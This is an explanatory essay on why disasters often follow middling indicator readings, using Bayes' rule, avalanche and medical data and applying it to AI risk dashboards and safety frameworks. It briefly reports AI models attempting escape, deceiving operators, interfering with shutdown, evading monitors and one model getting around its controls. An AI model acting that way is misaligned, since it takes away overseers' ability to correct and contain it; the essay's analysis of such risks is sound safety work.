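# Do AI disasters follow ordinary-looking indicators more often than alarming ones?

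## Two questions that are easily confused

Engineers, doctors, volcanologists and bank regulators try to foresee disasters by watching indicators, which are measurements they think are related to the chance of a disaster, such as a patient's pulse, the tremor under a volcano or the debts of a banking system. Most readings are ordinary, some are middling and a few are alarming, and many organisations colour the three bands green, amber and red. Since 2023, AI companies have started using indicators too. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

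Anyone who works this way has to judge whether severe failures mostly follow alarming readings or ones that looked middling or ordinary. The answer determines how reassuring it is when no reading is red. For example, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rated 18 language models on risks such as cyberattack, self-replication and manipulation, and placed none in the red zone, though most were yellow for manipulation. Those models are now old. In a later edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found newer reasoning models considerably better at persuasion than the previous generation.

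Some readers of a table like that will conclude that the danger has not arrived yet, and others will reply that accidents in other fields have often followed similar readings. *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a more pessimistic position. It argues that AI systems have already tried to escape, but only a small fraction of the time and in contrived laboratory scenarios, and that indisputably alarming behaviour may never appear.

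Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two questions: what share of disasters followed an ordinary reading, and whether an ordinary reading is more dangerous than an alarming one. Most disasters can follow ordinary readings even if an ordinary reading is far less dangerous than an alarming one.

### The instruments

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an elaborate indicator for loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer contain an AI system or shut it down. The researchers ran 13 models through 29 tasks and scored each model on three factors: motives that diverge from what people want, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a model rates high only if it has all three. Across the models, the result correlated at 0.84 with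 the rate of failure in 400 simulated cases. For single pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57. The researchers had to use simulations because nobody can safely observe real loss of control. Some of the correlation was to be expected, because a case counted as a failure only if the model also evaded the monitor, and the score already included the ability to evade monitoring.

A threshold is a value of an indicator, set in advance, at which someone must respond. OpenAI, for example, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model can give meaningful help to novices who want to create a known threat. A tripwire is a specific observable event that an organisation has named in advance and that triggers a fixed response without further debate. A company might decide, for example, to stop every running copy of a model at once if the model copies its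 own weights to an outside machine. Tripwires leave less to judgement at the time, because whether a file was transferred is a matter of fact, while someone has to estimate whether a model can give "meaningful help".

Dashboards show several indicators together so that people can judge the overall level of risk. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed one for governments and companies, with levels from 0 (white) to 5 (black). At level 1 (green), researchers have seen worrying behaviour only in experiments or controlled tests. Level 2 (yellow) covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. By level 4 (red), incidents are widespread and measurable harm has occurred. The paper notes that the AI systems involved may already be in use at scale by then, which is a good reason to pay attention at level 2.

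Frontier safety frameworks tie these instruments to decisions. They are policies published by AI companies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require, and the best-known is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies differ in how they define their risk tiers, how often they test, and how much of a buffer they leave between a test result and the threshold.

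The colours matter because they change what a developer does. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out rules for models whose weights anyone may download. Green means full release, yellow means a staged or restricted release, and red means that the developer suspends the release. Red models therefore get the strongest response. Whether they will also account for most of the trouble is a question about shares, which is separate from the question about rates, namely whether a red model is the most dangerous kind to release.

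### Share and rate

A reading's share of disasters is the fraction of all recorded disasters that came after that reading. The rate of disaster for a reading is the fraction of times that a disaster followed when the indicator gave that reading. In probability notation, the share is P(reading | disaster) and the rate is P(disaster | reading), where the bar means "given".

Bayes' rule connects them. Take the occasions on which the indicator gave a certain reading and a disaster followed. To find their proportion among all occasions, one can start from the reading and multiply P(reading) by P(disaster | reading), or start from the disaster and multiply P(disaster) by P(reading | disaster). Both routes must arrive at the same number, so

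P(reading | disaster) = P(disaster | reading) × P(reading) / P(disaster)

In words, the share equals the rate, times how common the reading is, divided by how common disasters are overall. The overall frequency of disasters is the same for every reading, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

share of amber / share of red = (rate at amber / rate at red) × (frequency of amber / frequency of red)

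If amber is a fifth as dangerous as red but nine times as common, it will account for 1.8 times as many disasters as red. In the pessimists' scenario, a limiting case of the same formula, no alarming reading ever appears, so P(red) and red's share of disasters are both zero, however dangerous a red reading would have been.

How common a reading is should be measured by exposure, meaning the number of people, runs or days at risk while the indicator shows that reading. Eyland (2018), in *Avalanche Danger Ratings and Deaths, Putting Things into Perspective*, illustrates this with two raffles. One has a single winner among 100 tickets, and the other has ten winners among 100,000. Most winners hold tickets from the big raffle, but a ticket in the small one is a hundred times as likely to win. A list of winners isn't enough to work this out, just as a list of disasters isn't enough to work out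 the risk at each reading. For avalanches, we need to count the skiers exposed at each danger rating as well as the deaths.

The two numbers also tend to reach different people. Accident investigators start with an accident and look back at what the indicator showed, so a collection of their reports gives the share of accidents that followed each kind of reading. An operator looking at this morning's reading wants to know how likely an accident is this afternoon. Estimating that rate also requires records of the mornings when the indicator looked the same and nothing went wrong, and few people write reports about those.

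### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has watched a hazardous system for 10,000 weeks. The system ran every week with the same number of people at risk, so exposure can be measured in weeks. The figures are invented.

| Reading | Weeks | Rate of disaster | Expected disasters | Share of disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 24% |
| Amber | 900 | 2% | 18 | 49% |
| Red | 100 | 10% | 10 | 27% |
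| All | 10,000 | 0.37% | 37 | 100% |

This is a good indicator, since a red week is 100 times as dangerous as a green one and five times as dangerous as an amber one. Even so, 27 of the 37 disasters, or 73%, come in weeks that are not red, and amber weeks have the largest share. This happens because red weeks are rare, not because the measurement is faulty, people ignored warnings, or moderate readings cause disasters through some hidden mechanism.

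Only a large rise in the disaster rate of red weeks would overturn this pattern. The rate would have to climb from 10% to 18% for red to match amber's 18 disasters. For red to account for half of all disasters, there would have to be 27 disasters in the 100 red weeks, which would make a red week 270 times as dangerous as a green one.

In this example, the answer also depends heavily on what counts as ordinary. If "ordinary-looking" means anything short of red, 73% of the disasters followed ordinary-looking readings. If it means green alone, the figure is 24%, slightly below red's 27%. If the organisation had classed amber weeks as red too, the same history would contain 1,000 red weeks with 28 disasters among them, and three quarters of the disasters would have followed an alarming reading. But a red reading would mean much less, because the disaster rate in red weeks would fall from 10%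 to 2.8%. So a claim that "most disasters come after moderate warnings" is hard to interpret without knowing where the boundaries were set, and why.

Both the rate and the share are useful for decisions. Suppose that stopping work for a week removes that week's risk entirely. Stopping in every red week then means losing ten weeks of work for each disaster avoided, compared with 50 weeks in amber and 1,000 in green. The rate shows where stopping for a week prevents the most disasters. The share limits how many disasters a policy can prevent, and stopping only in red weeks would not prevent 27 of the 37.

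### What counts as a disaster

A disaster here means the severe failure that people watch an indicator to avoid, such as a death on a ski slope, a cardiac arrest, an eruption, a market crash or an explosion at a chemical plant. Near misses, which could have become disasters but did not, belong in a separate count. The definition has to stay the same across the indicator readings being compared, because a record that includes every injury can give quite different shares from one that includes only deaths.

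No AI catastrophe on the scale that the frameworks address has happened, which is a problem for the definition however it is worded. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, describes catastrophic risks in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) as having widespread consequences that are hard to reverse, and acknowledges that the conditions that could trigger them are poorly understood. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call loss of control hypothetical, although they list many experiments in which models deceived their operators or interfered with a shutdown.

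With no disasters, the share for any reading is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The rate can still be bounded, because occasions without a disaster provide some information. If a reading has come up n times without a disaster, and those occasions were independent and alike, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 such occasions, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. But successive AI models are neither independent nor alike, since each generation is more capable than the last, so a disaster-free record with weaker models provides little evidence about stronger ones.

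Smaller AI incidents, by contrast, are common. The World Internet Conference cites a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor logged about 2,700 media-reported incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. Many involve fraud with faked voices or images, or the spread of false content. Changes in press coverage and collection methods can move these totals, so they do not measure how fast real harm is growing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that were closer to the frameworks' concerns and were serious, though far short of a catastrophe. One of OpenAI's models got around its controls and affected real infrastructure, and misconfigured test environments allowed Anthropic's models to reach outside systems.

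Incidents like these can show how a particular warning came to be missing or was misread. To calculate the share of disasters that followed ordinary-looking indicators, we would also need the indicator readings from before each disaster. To calculate how often disasters follow such readings, we would need to know how many similar runs ended without one. A count of media reports provides neither piece of information. Avalanche forecasters and hospitals have recorded readings, exposure and outcomes for many years, so in fields like theirs we can check the worked example's arithmetic against real deaths.

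## Why the common, moderate readings produce most disasters

Take an indicator with several bands. Write nᵢ for the exposure in band i and pᵢ for the rate of disaster there. On average the band produces nᵢpᵢ disasters, so its share of the total is

share of band i = nᵢpᵢ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + nₖpₖ)

As in the comparison of amber and red, the total cancels out. The middle band (m) produces more disasters than the top band (t) when nₘpₘ is larger than nₜpₜ, or equivalently when

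nₘ / nₜ > pₜ / pₘ

The left side is how common the middle band is relative to the top band, and the right side is how dangerous the top band is relative to the middle band.

The number of disasters rises from one band to the next higher one as long as danger grows faster than exposure shrinks. Depending on where that stops, the largest share may come from the bottom band, a middle one or the top one. Finding out which requires data from each field.

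A small top band can produce most of the disasters only if its disaster rate is much higher than the rate elsewhere. If the band holds a fraction f of the exposure, its rate must be (1 − f)/f times the average rate elsewhere for it to account for half of all disasters. That is 9 times for a band with 10% of the exposure, 49 times for 2%, and 99 times for 1%.

### Rose's prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this arithmetic famous in medicine in the 1980s. His clearest example was the chance of having a child with Down syndrome, which rises steeply with the mother's age.

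| Mother's age | Share of Down syndrome births | Share of all births | Rate relative to mothers under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 51% | 78% | 1 |
| 30–34 | 20% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 35–39 | 16% | 5% | 5.3 |
| 40–44 | 11% | 0.95% | 19 |
| 45 and over | 2% | 0.05% | 49 |

Mothers aged 40 to 44 had a rate of 13.1 per 1,000 births, about 19 times the 0.7 per 1,000 for mothers under 30. But births to the younger group were 82 times as common, so that group had more than four times as many cases. The largest share of cases therefore came from the lowest-risk group rather than a moderate-risk one. If more women in that population had waited until their late thirties to have children, the older groups would have had a larger share of the cases, even with the same rate at every age.

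Rose's second example was heart disease. A British trial had examined middle-aged men for risk factors and for early signs of poor blood supply to the heart. Only 2% of the men had both, and 22% of those men had a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% of all the men. Yet this group accounted for just 12% of the heart attacks. Rose had long joked to friends that his own risk factors were so low that a sudden death would surprise him. He wondered which other disease was most likely to kill a man like him, then realised that, in a Western country, it was still coronary heart disease.

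Rose was mainly interested in what this meant for prevention. Doctors could find and treat the people at highest risk, or governments could try to lower everyone's risk a little. Using data from a long-running American study, he calculated that lowering the population's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. He called it the "prevention paradox" that a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering little to each person who takes part. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* gives minimum alcohol prices as an example of a controversial policy that this reasoning can justify.

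Later work on blood pressure is consistent with Rose's findings. *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, a paper from the Global Burden of Disease project, notes that most of the harm occurs among people whose pressure is only moderately raised. Unlike with Down syndrome, the group with the most harm is in the middle of the risk range.

### Avalanche deaths at "considerable"

Avalanche forecasters in Europe and North America rate danger on a five-level scale: low, moderate, considerable, high and very high (or extreme). According to *Danger levels*, a guide from SLF, the Swiss institute that issues the national forecast, about half of avalanche deaths happen at level 3 (considerable), which covers around 30% of the winter. Level 2 (moderate) covers half the winter and accounts for 30% of the deaths. Level 4 (high) accounts for about 10% of the deaths, but it applies on only 2.1% of winter days.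 *Avalanche Danger Scale*, from the European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS), also puts about half of fatal accidents at level 3.

Dividing the share of deaths by the share of days gives a rough idea of how deadly an average day is at each danger level. In the Swiss figures, an average day at "high" is nearly three times as deadly as one at "considerable". This comparison doesn't measure the risk to each skier, because the number of people on the slopes varies from day to day.

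Some avalanche professionals have nevertheless concluded from the death counts that "considerable" is the riskiest level. To estimate how many deaths to expect at each level based only on how many people were out, Eyland used daily park passes as a stand-in for the number of skiers at Rogers Pass, a popular ski-touring area in British Columbia's Glacier National Park. For every skier who went out at "high" in the winter of 2016–17, about 28 went out at "considerable", 46 at "moderate" and 25 at "low". If skiing had been equally dangerous at every level, deaths would have occurred in roughly the same proportions.

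These figures give the ratio of deaths at which the two levels would be equally dangerous per skier. They do not show that "high" is 28 times as dangerous as "considerable", because Eyland did not count deaths at Rogers Pass or measure the risk there. If there were ten deaths at "considerable" for each death at "high", for example, "high" would be 2.8 times as dangerous per skier.

The figures are also uncertain. They come from one place and one winter, and the count of day passes leaves out people with season passes. For the following winter, Eyland had to use the number of parked cars instead. His records of closed areas were too faulty to use, so the calculation doesn't account for where people skied. It uses the treeline ratings, which were "high" on only 2% of days, or about three days in his data. In the alpine zone, higher up, the rating was "high" on 12% of days, and the break-even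 figures there could be quite different.

The Swiss researchers Techel, Zweifel and Winkler (2015) measured the risk itself, with much more data. *Analysis of avalanche risk factors in backcountry terrain based on usage frequency* compared 179 severe accidents with about 15,600 trip reports that skiers had posted on two mountaineering websites. Days rated "moderate" had 56% of the touring and 42% of the accidents, while days rated "considerable" had 26% of the touring and 52% of the accidents. The risk per tour was about 2.7 times as high at "moderate" as at "low", and it rose by almost the same factor again at "considerable".

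A few enthusiasts write a large share of these trip reports, and the reports contain little detail about the slopes people crossed. Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk taken*, used GPS tracks instead. They placed a point every ten metres along 7,355 tours, kept the 2.1 million points in avalanche terrain, and compared them with 784 accidents in which an avalanche caught at least one person.

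| Danger level | Share of GPS points | Accidents | Share of accidents | Risk relative to "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 24.9% | 29 | 4% | 1 |
| 2, moderate | 55.4% | 353 | 45% | 5.5 |
| 3, considerable | 19.7% | 401 | 51% | 17.5 |
| 4, high | 0.05% | 1 | 0.1% | 17.4 |

From "moderate" to "considerable", exposure falls to about 36% of its previous level while the risk rises 3.2 times, so the number of accidents increases slightly, from 353 to 401. From "considerable" to "high", exposure falls by a factor of about 400. To produce as many accidents as "considerable", "high" would have to be about 400 times as dangerous per metre skied.

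We can't tell from the Swiss data whether skiing is any more dangerous at "high" than at "considerable". The estimated risk is the same at both levels, but the estimate for "high" rests on a single accident, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a tenth of the risk at "considerable" to seven times that risk. This uncertainty matters a lot to someone deciding whether to ski on a "high" day, but it barely affects each level's share of accidents, since even a sevenfold risk would have meant seven accidents instead of one.

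The share of disasters at each danger level also depends on what counts as a disaster. Level 4 ("High") accounts for about 10% of deaths in SLF's figures but only 0.1% of accidents in the GPS study. SLF counts all avalanche deaths, whereas Winkler and colleagues counted accidents on ski and snowboard tours, most of which killed nobody. At level 4, avalanches can also reach people on roads and in buildings who did not choose to go touring.

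### What goes wrong without exposure

Without exposure figures, people can mistake a popular time or place for a dangerous one. In the study by Techel and colleagues, weekends made up 29% of the days but had 56% of the severe accidents. They also had 56% of the touring, so the risk per tour was the same as on weekdays. Similarly, 77% of the accidents happened in fine weather, when 81% of the touring took place.

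Some safety rules contain such mistakes. Werner Munter's "reduction method", which many ski tourers use to plan a route, was developed when researchers had accident records but no good figures for backcountry traffic. It assumes that the danger doubles from one level to the next. Accola (2022), in *Avalanche risk recalculated*, explains that the GPS study found an increase of about four times. Munter's method also assumes that avoiding slopes in the northern half of the compass cuts the risk to a third. After accounting for skiers' preference for north-facing slopes, Winkler and colleagues found that the northern half was only 1.7 times as risky as the southern half. The method had therefore underestimated the effect of the danger level and overestimated the effect of slope direction.

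Trends over time need the same correction. *Risk Management Trends in U.S. Backcountry Avalanche Accidents*, by McCammon and McNeil, reports that winter use of the American backcountry has grown at least eightfold since 1995, while the number of deaths has stayed about level. The death rate per outing must have fallen to roughly an eighth of what it was, which the annual count does not show. McCammon and McNeil also found that the parties in fatal accidents increasingly included people who had training or had taken steps to manage the risk. They partly blame overconfidence, which may be right, but the same trend would appear if training had become more common among everyone on the slopes. Accident reports alone cannot separate the two explanations.

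Measuring the absolute risk is harder still. Winkler (2016) describes a Swiss study whose researchers spent two winters counting skiers around Davos by direct observation, with registration lists and with light barriers. They extrapolated to the whole of the Swiss Alps and estimated about 1.3 deaths per 100,000 touring days. GPS tracks cannot provide this kind of figure, because nobody knows what fraction of all tours they represent. They can still provide the risk at one danger level relative to another if that fraction is the same at both, because it then cancels out.

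### Is "considerable" an ordinary reading?

The avalanche figures are weaker evidence than they seem that disasters follow middling signals, because "considerable" is a serious warning despite being the third level of five. Forecasters use only three of the levels 98% of the time, so "considerable" is the highest rating that most ski tourers will ever go out in. SLF describes it as a "critical avalanche situation" and advises inexperienced people to stay on open runs and trails.

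If level 3 counts as alarming, about 60% of Swiss avalanche deaths followed an alarming reading. About 35% followed the two lower levels, which SLF describes as "mostly favourable" and "generally favourable". Ordinary-looking conditions therefore preceded a substantial share of deaths, but well short of a majority. The claim that most avalanche deaths follow middling warnings depends more on 3 being the middle number on the scale than on the conditions the forecast describes.

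Conditions also vary widely within level 3. EAWS notes that near the top of the level, skiers see many alarm signs, such as cracks shooting through the snow and fresh avalanches. Near the bottom these signs are missing, so people often choose riskier terrain, mostly without realising it.

### Better predictors and their limits

Critics argue that Rose's paradox partly reflects the crude indicators of his time. Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, point out that he compared population-wide measures with treating people for a single raised risk factor, such as a total cholesterol above 6.2 millimoles per litre. By 2006, doctors were combining age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors into one estimate of a patient's risk. Almost everyone who already had heart disease qualified for a cholesterol-lowering drug, whatever their cholesterol level. Manuel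 and colleagues argue that these changes call for a fresh assessment of Rose's preference for population-wide measures.

The formula supports this point. A better predictor moves many of the people who will fall ill from the middle band to the top one, which raises pₜ and lowers pₘ. With a perfect predictor, every case would come from the top band. The strength of the paradox in a given field therefore depends partly on how good the indicator is and partly on how common each level of risk is.

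Avalanche forecasts offer a good test because they include more than a danger level. At level 2 ("moderate") and above, the Swiss forecast also names the elevations and slope directions where the danger is greatest. Winkler and colleagues found that 86% of accidents at these levels happened within the named elevations and 92% within the named directions. Slopes that met both criteria were nearly six times as risky as the rest. On a "moderate" day, they were about twice as risky as other slopes on a "considerable" day, one level higher. Many of the accidents that followed a moderate reading therefore happened in places that the full forecast had identified as the most dangerous.

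Combining indicators does not always help, however, and the method matters. In the British heart trial, the top group included only men with both risk factors and early signs of disease. Their rate of heart attacks was very high, but so few men met both conditions that the group had only 12% of the heart attacks. If doctors add the factors into a score instead, they can set the cut-off lower and catch more future cases, but they then have to treat more people who would have stayed well.

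Population-wide measures and medical treatment appear to have prevented similar numbers of deaths from heart disease. Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022), in *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, pooled 22 studies of the decline in heart deaths in rich countries since 1970. They credited 48% of the decline to population-wide reductions in risk factors and 42% to medical care, though individual estimates ranged from 19% to 73% for the first and from 25% to 56% for the second. Rose was right that measures aimed at whole populations can save many lives, but so can treating people at high risk.

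### What would count as exposure for AI

Applying the formula to AI requires deciding what to count. The number of users is the easiest figure to understand, but it gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe as to someone who lets a model run a company's servers. Counting runs, the separate tasks a model carries out, is better, though runs differ enormously in length and in how much damage they could do.

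The GPS study had a similar problem, because much of any ski tour crosses ground where no avalanche can happen. Winkler and colleagues dropped every point in flat terrain or dense forest, which removed 58% of the points but only 3% of the accidents. The equivalent for AI would be to count only the runs in which the disaster in question is possible. For loss of control, that might mean the hours models spend acting with access to outside systems and without a person approving each step. For help with biological weapons, it might mean the number of people who have access to the model and some intention to misuse it, which is far harder to estimate. A single exposure figure for "AI risk" would combine these different measures.

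Autonomy needs particular care because it affects both terms of the formula. Giving a model permission to execute code, spend money or use passwords creates more occasions for something to go badly wrong, and probably also makes each run more dangerous. Separating runs by the permissions granted would let people compare like with like, as the Swiss researchers did when they compared danger levels within avalanche terrain.

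Suppose a model rated yellow carries out ten million autonomous runs a month, and a model rated red carries out 10,000 for a small group of vetted customers. The yellow model would cause more disasters unless the red one were more than 1,000 times as likely to cause one on each run. Readers of a table that lists only the colours would give nearly all their attention to the red model.

Risk scores rarely come with figures like these, for some fairly mundane reasons. Developers usually test a model before release, when it has no users to count. After release, detailed traffic figures can be commercially sensitive, and the businesses that build products on the model often decide what permissions it gets. If anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot count the runs.

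The commercial obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because a company could provide enough data to estimate relative risks without revealing its total traffic. It could publish the number of incidents at each level of autonomy and the proportion of runs at each level, taken from a representative sample. The Swiss researchers similarly did not need to know the total number of ski tours. The method would fail if the sample covered some levels better than others, for instance if customers with the riskiest uses opted out of logging more often.

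Skiers go out at several danger levels every winter, so those levels can be compared. If every AI model in wide use has a yellow reading, yellow's share of incidents will be 100% whether yellow models are very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all, and better reporting can't change that.

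## Why extreme outcomes often follow less extreme readings

Most disasters, however severe, can follow middling readings simply because those readings are more common. The most severe disasters also tend to follow less extreme readings because indicators are imperfect. Unless an indicator tracks a danger almost perfectly, an outcome so bad that it happens once in 30,000 times will usually follow a reading that is raised but far from a record.

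### Regression in the tails

In the 1880s the statistician Francis Galton found that very tall parents had tall children, but that the children were on average closer to ordinary height. Very tall people also have parents who are, on average, closer to ordinary height. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly related. Indicator readings and the outcomes that follow them are imperfectly related, so extreme outcomes tend to follow less extreme readings.

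To put numbers on this, measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A quantity that follows the normal distribution (the bell curve) goes above 1 about 16% of the time, above 2 about 2.3%, above 3 about 0.13% and above 4 about 0.003%. Suppose the reading and the outcome are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of the two also follows a bell curve, and that their correlation is r. Then the readings that came before outcomes of size y average r × y, and they scatter around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). For an outcome 4 standard deviations out, this gives:

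| Correlation r | Average reading beforehand | Chance it was above 2 | Chance it was above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 87% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | over 99.9% | 92% |

It helps to write the outcome as a sum:

outcome = r × reading + √(1 − r²) × everything else

"Everything else" stands for the causes that the indicator misses, also measured in standard deviations. When r is 0.5, the most likely way to reach an outcome of 4 is a reading of 2 together with other causes at about 3.5. The unmeasured causes of such a disaster are therefore more extreme than the reading. The reading is the more extreme of the two only when r is above about 0.71.

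High readings are still more dangerous than lower ones. With r at 0.5, an outcome beyond 4 standard deviations is about 39 times as likely after a reading of 4 as after a reading of 2. But readings near 2 are about 400 times as common, so they come before roughly ten times as many of these outcomes. An alarm set at 3 would go off 90 times as often before such an outcome as in general, but it would still miss 88% of them.

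A reading of 2 is also unusual, since only about one reading in 44 is higher. With r at 0.5, the reading before an outcome of 4 is below 1 about 12% of the time, and above 3 equally often. So regression in the tails explains why extreme outcomes follow less extreme readings, but it does not explain why they would follow ordinary ones, unless the indicator is poor.

Real indicators of AI risk may well correlate with outcomes weakly enough for this to matter. Huang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.57 between variables that were not normally distributed. If they had been, a reading more than 3 standard deviations above the mean would have come before only 19% of outcomes 4 standard deviations above the mean.

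### Tail dependence

A correlation mostly describes ordinary days, because they make up nearly all of the data, so it may be a poor guide to how two quantities behave when one of them is extreme. Statisticians measure that behavior separately, using the coefficient of tail dependence. They take the cases in which the outcome was in its worst 5%, for example, and calculate how often the reading was in its own top 5%. They then repeat the calculation for 1%, 0.1% and so on. The coefficient is the value that these proportions approach.

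In the normal model, for any correlation below 1, the chance that the indicator was as extreme as the disaster falls toward zero as disasters become more extreme. With r at 0.5, a disaster in the top 5% has a 24% chance of following an indicator reading in the top 5%. The same chance is 13% for the top 1% and 5% for the top 0.1%.

Some other models with the same correlation multiply two normal quantities by the same random factor, which is usually close to 1 but occasionally large. When the factor is large, both quantities become extreme together. In one standard version, Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the chance that one quantity is extreme when the other is levels off at about 25% instead of falling to zero. The shared factor could be panic in a market, or a storm that strains every part of a power grid.

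*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) shows how large an error can result from wrongly assuming independence. The Nasdaq share index falls by 10% in a day about once in four years, or roughly one trading day in a thousand. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen once in about 4 million years. Yet markets have had many crashes of that total size in recent decades, because large losses come in bursts. Treating an indicator and an outcome as independent is the same error, although they are two quantities rather than one quantity on successive days.

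With tail dependence, alarming readings come before a larger share of the worst outcomes than the normal model predicts, which helps anyone relying on the indicator. The relation between indicator and outcome can also weaken at the extremes, for instance when a gauge reaches the top of its scale while the danger keeps rising. Data from ordinary days can't show which of these will happen.

### Disasters with many parts

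Some disasters result from the combined effect of several causes, each with its own indicator. Imagine ten independent parts, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a disaster that happens when their total is 4 standard deviations above average. The total has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so it has to reach 12.6. That is an average of only about 1.3 per part, a level each part exceeds one day in ten. In roughly seven out of ten such disasters, no part is above 3.

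A single part is extremely unlikely to supply the whole excess. The density of a normal distribution is proportional to e^(−x²/2), and the densities of independent parts multiply, so the joint density depends on the sum of the squares. Ten parts at 1.26 give e^(−8). One part at 12.6, with the others at their averages, gives e^(−80), which is smaller by a factor of about 10³¹.

The opposite happens with heavy tails, where the chance of a large value falls slowly as the value grows. Suppose each of the ten parts exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), a power law, and the disaster requires a total of 1,000. The chance that one part exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 3,200, while the chance that two exceed 500 each is about 1 in 2.8 million. A very large total is therefore nearly always due to one part.

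*The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe* (Biswas, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses the established names for these patterns, "conspiracy" for light tails and "catastrophe" for heavy ones. The paper distinguishes them by dividing the chance that the largest part exceeds some high level by the chance that the total does. As the level rises, this ratio approaches 0 for light-tailed distributions such as the normal and 1 for heavy-tailed ones.

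Their main result is that a system can move from one pattern to the other without any change in the shocks it receives. They modelled the size of a bacterium at birth as a random factor multiplied by (α × the size of its parent at birth + a constant). In one version, the random factor always stayed between 0.5 and 2. With α below 0.5, cell sizes had a firm upper limit. Above 0.5, they had a power-law tail that grew heavier as α increased, and beyond about 1.03 they grew without limit. Real bacteria appear to stay in the range with a firm upper limit, so the other ranges are theoretical. But the mechanism is general, and modest shocks can produce extreme values when each step feeds strongly enough into the next.

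Before a light-tailed disaster, an operator would see many indicators somewhat raised, and only a display that combined them would look alarming. Before a heavy-tailed disaster, a single indicator might be far out of range while the others looked normal. The operator might also get no warning, because the extreme value could be the disaster itself.

### Normal accidents and the Swiss cheese model

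In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to produce accidents of the first kind. According to the summary of his theory in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), minor failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw if a system is both highly complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a problem in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because the system's design makes them likely sooner or later, even if each component seems to work as intended.

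Perrow's best-known example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped while workers were clearing a blockage in the plant's water purification system. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because someone had left two valves shut after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have shown the valves were shut. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down as designed.

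The relief valve then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators assumed it had closed. Cooling water kept escaping, but one instrument showed a high water level, so the operators cut back the emergency supply to avoid overfilling the system. More than two hours passed before someone closed another valve behind the stuck one. About half of the core melted, though nobody died.

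A blocked purifier, a valve in the wrong position and a misleading light are all routine faults at a large plant. An inspector who graded each one separately the day before an accident would have had little reason to rate any of them as alarming.

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is simpler. It compares each defence against an accident to a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. If four independent defences each fail one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If each deteriorates until it fails two times in ten, the risk of an accident becomes 16 times as high, although each defence is only twice as likely to fail. Often the defences are not independent. A cut in the maintenance budget can weaken all of them at once, which is the engineering equivalent of tail dependence.

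The two theories lead to different advice. In Reason's theory, adding another defence helps as long as its holes are in different places from those in the others. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding more interacting parts, and that society should give up some technologies. Researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control objected that some complex, tightly coupled organisations operate for years with very few serious accidents.

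Both theories also rely heavily on accident investigations, which leave out the days when the same small faults led to no accident. And not every disaster has this structure. Chin classes the use of an AI model to build a biological weapon as a linear risk, in which a dangerous capability leads fairly directly to harm. We could learn more from a single indicator of that capability than from a survey of small faults.

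### Volcano alert levels

Volcanoes provide a real test because many observatories publish an alert level and eruptions have clear starting dates. According to *Looking Back on the Mount Ontake Eruption*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, Ontake erupted at 11:52 on 27 September 2014, while its alert level was 1, "Normal". The Japan Meteorological Agency raised the level to 3 at 12:36. The eruption killed 58 people and left five missing, most of them hikers near the summit.

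The underlying readings had not been entirely normal. Yamaoka (2016), in *The Phreatic Eruption of Mt. Ontake Volcano in 2014*, reports that instruments had picked up low-frequency earthquakes, which often accompany moving fluids or gas. The agency left the alert level unchanged mainly because there were far fewer of these earthquakes than around Ontake's previous eruption, in 2007. That eruption had been very small and had hurt nobody, so the worse eruption, in 2014, followed the weaker signal.

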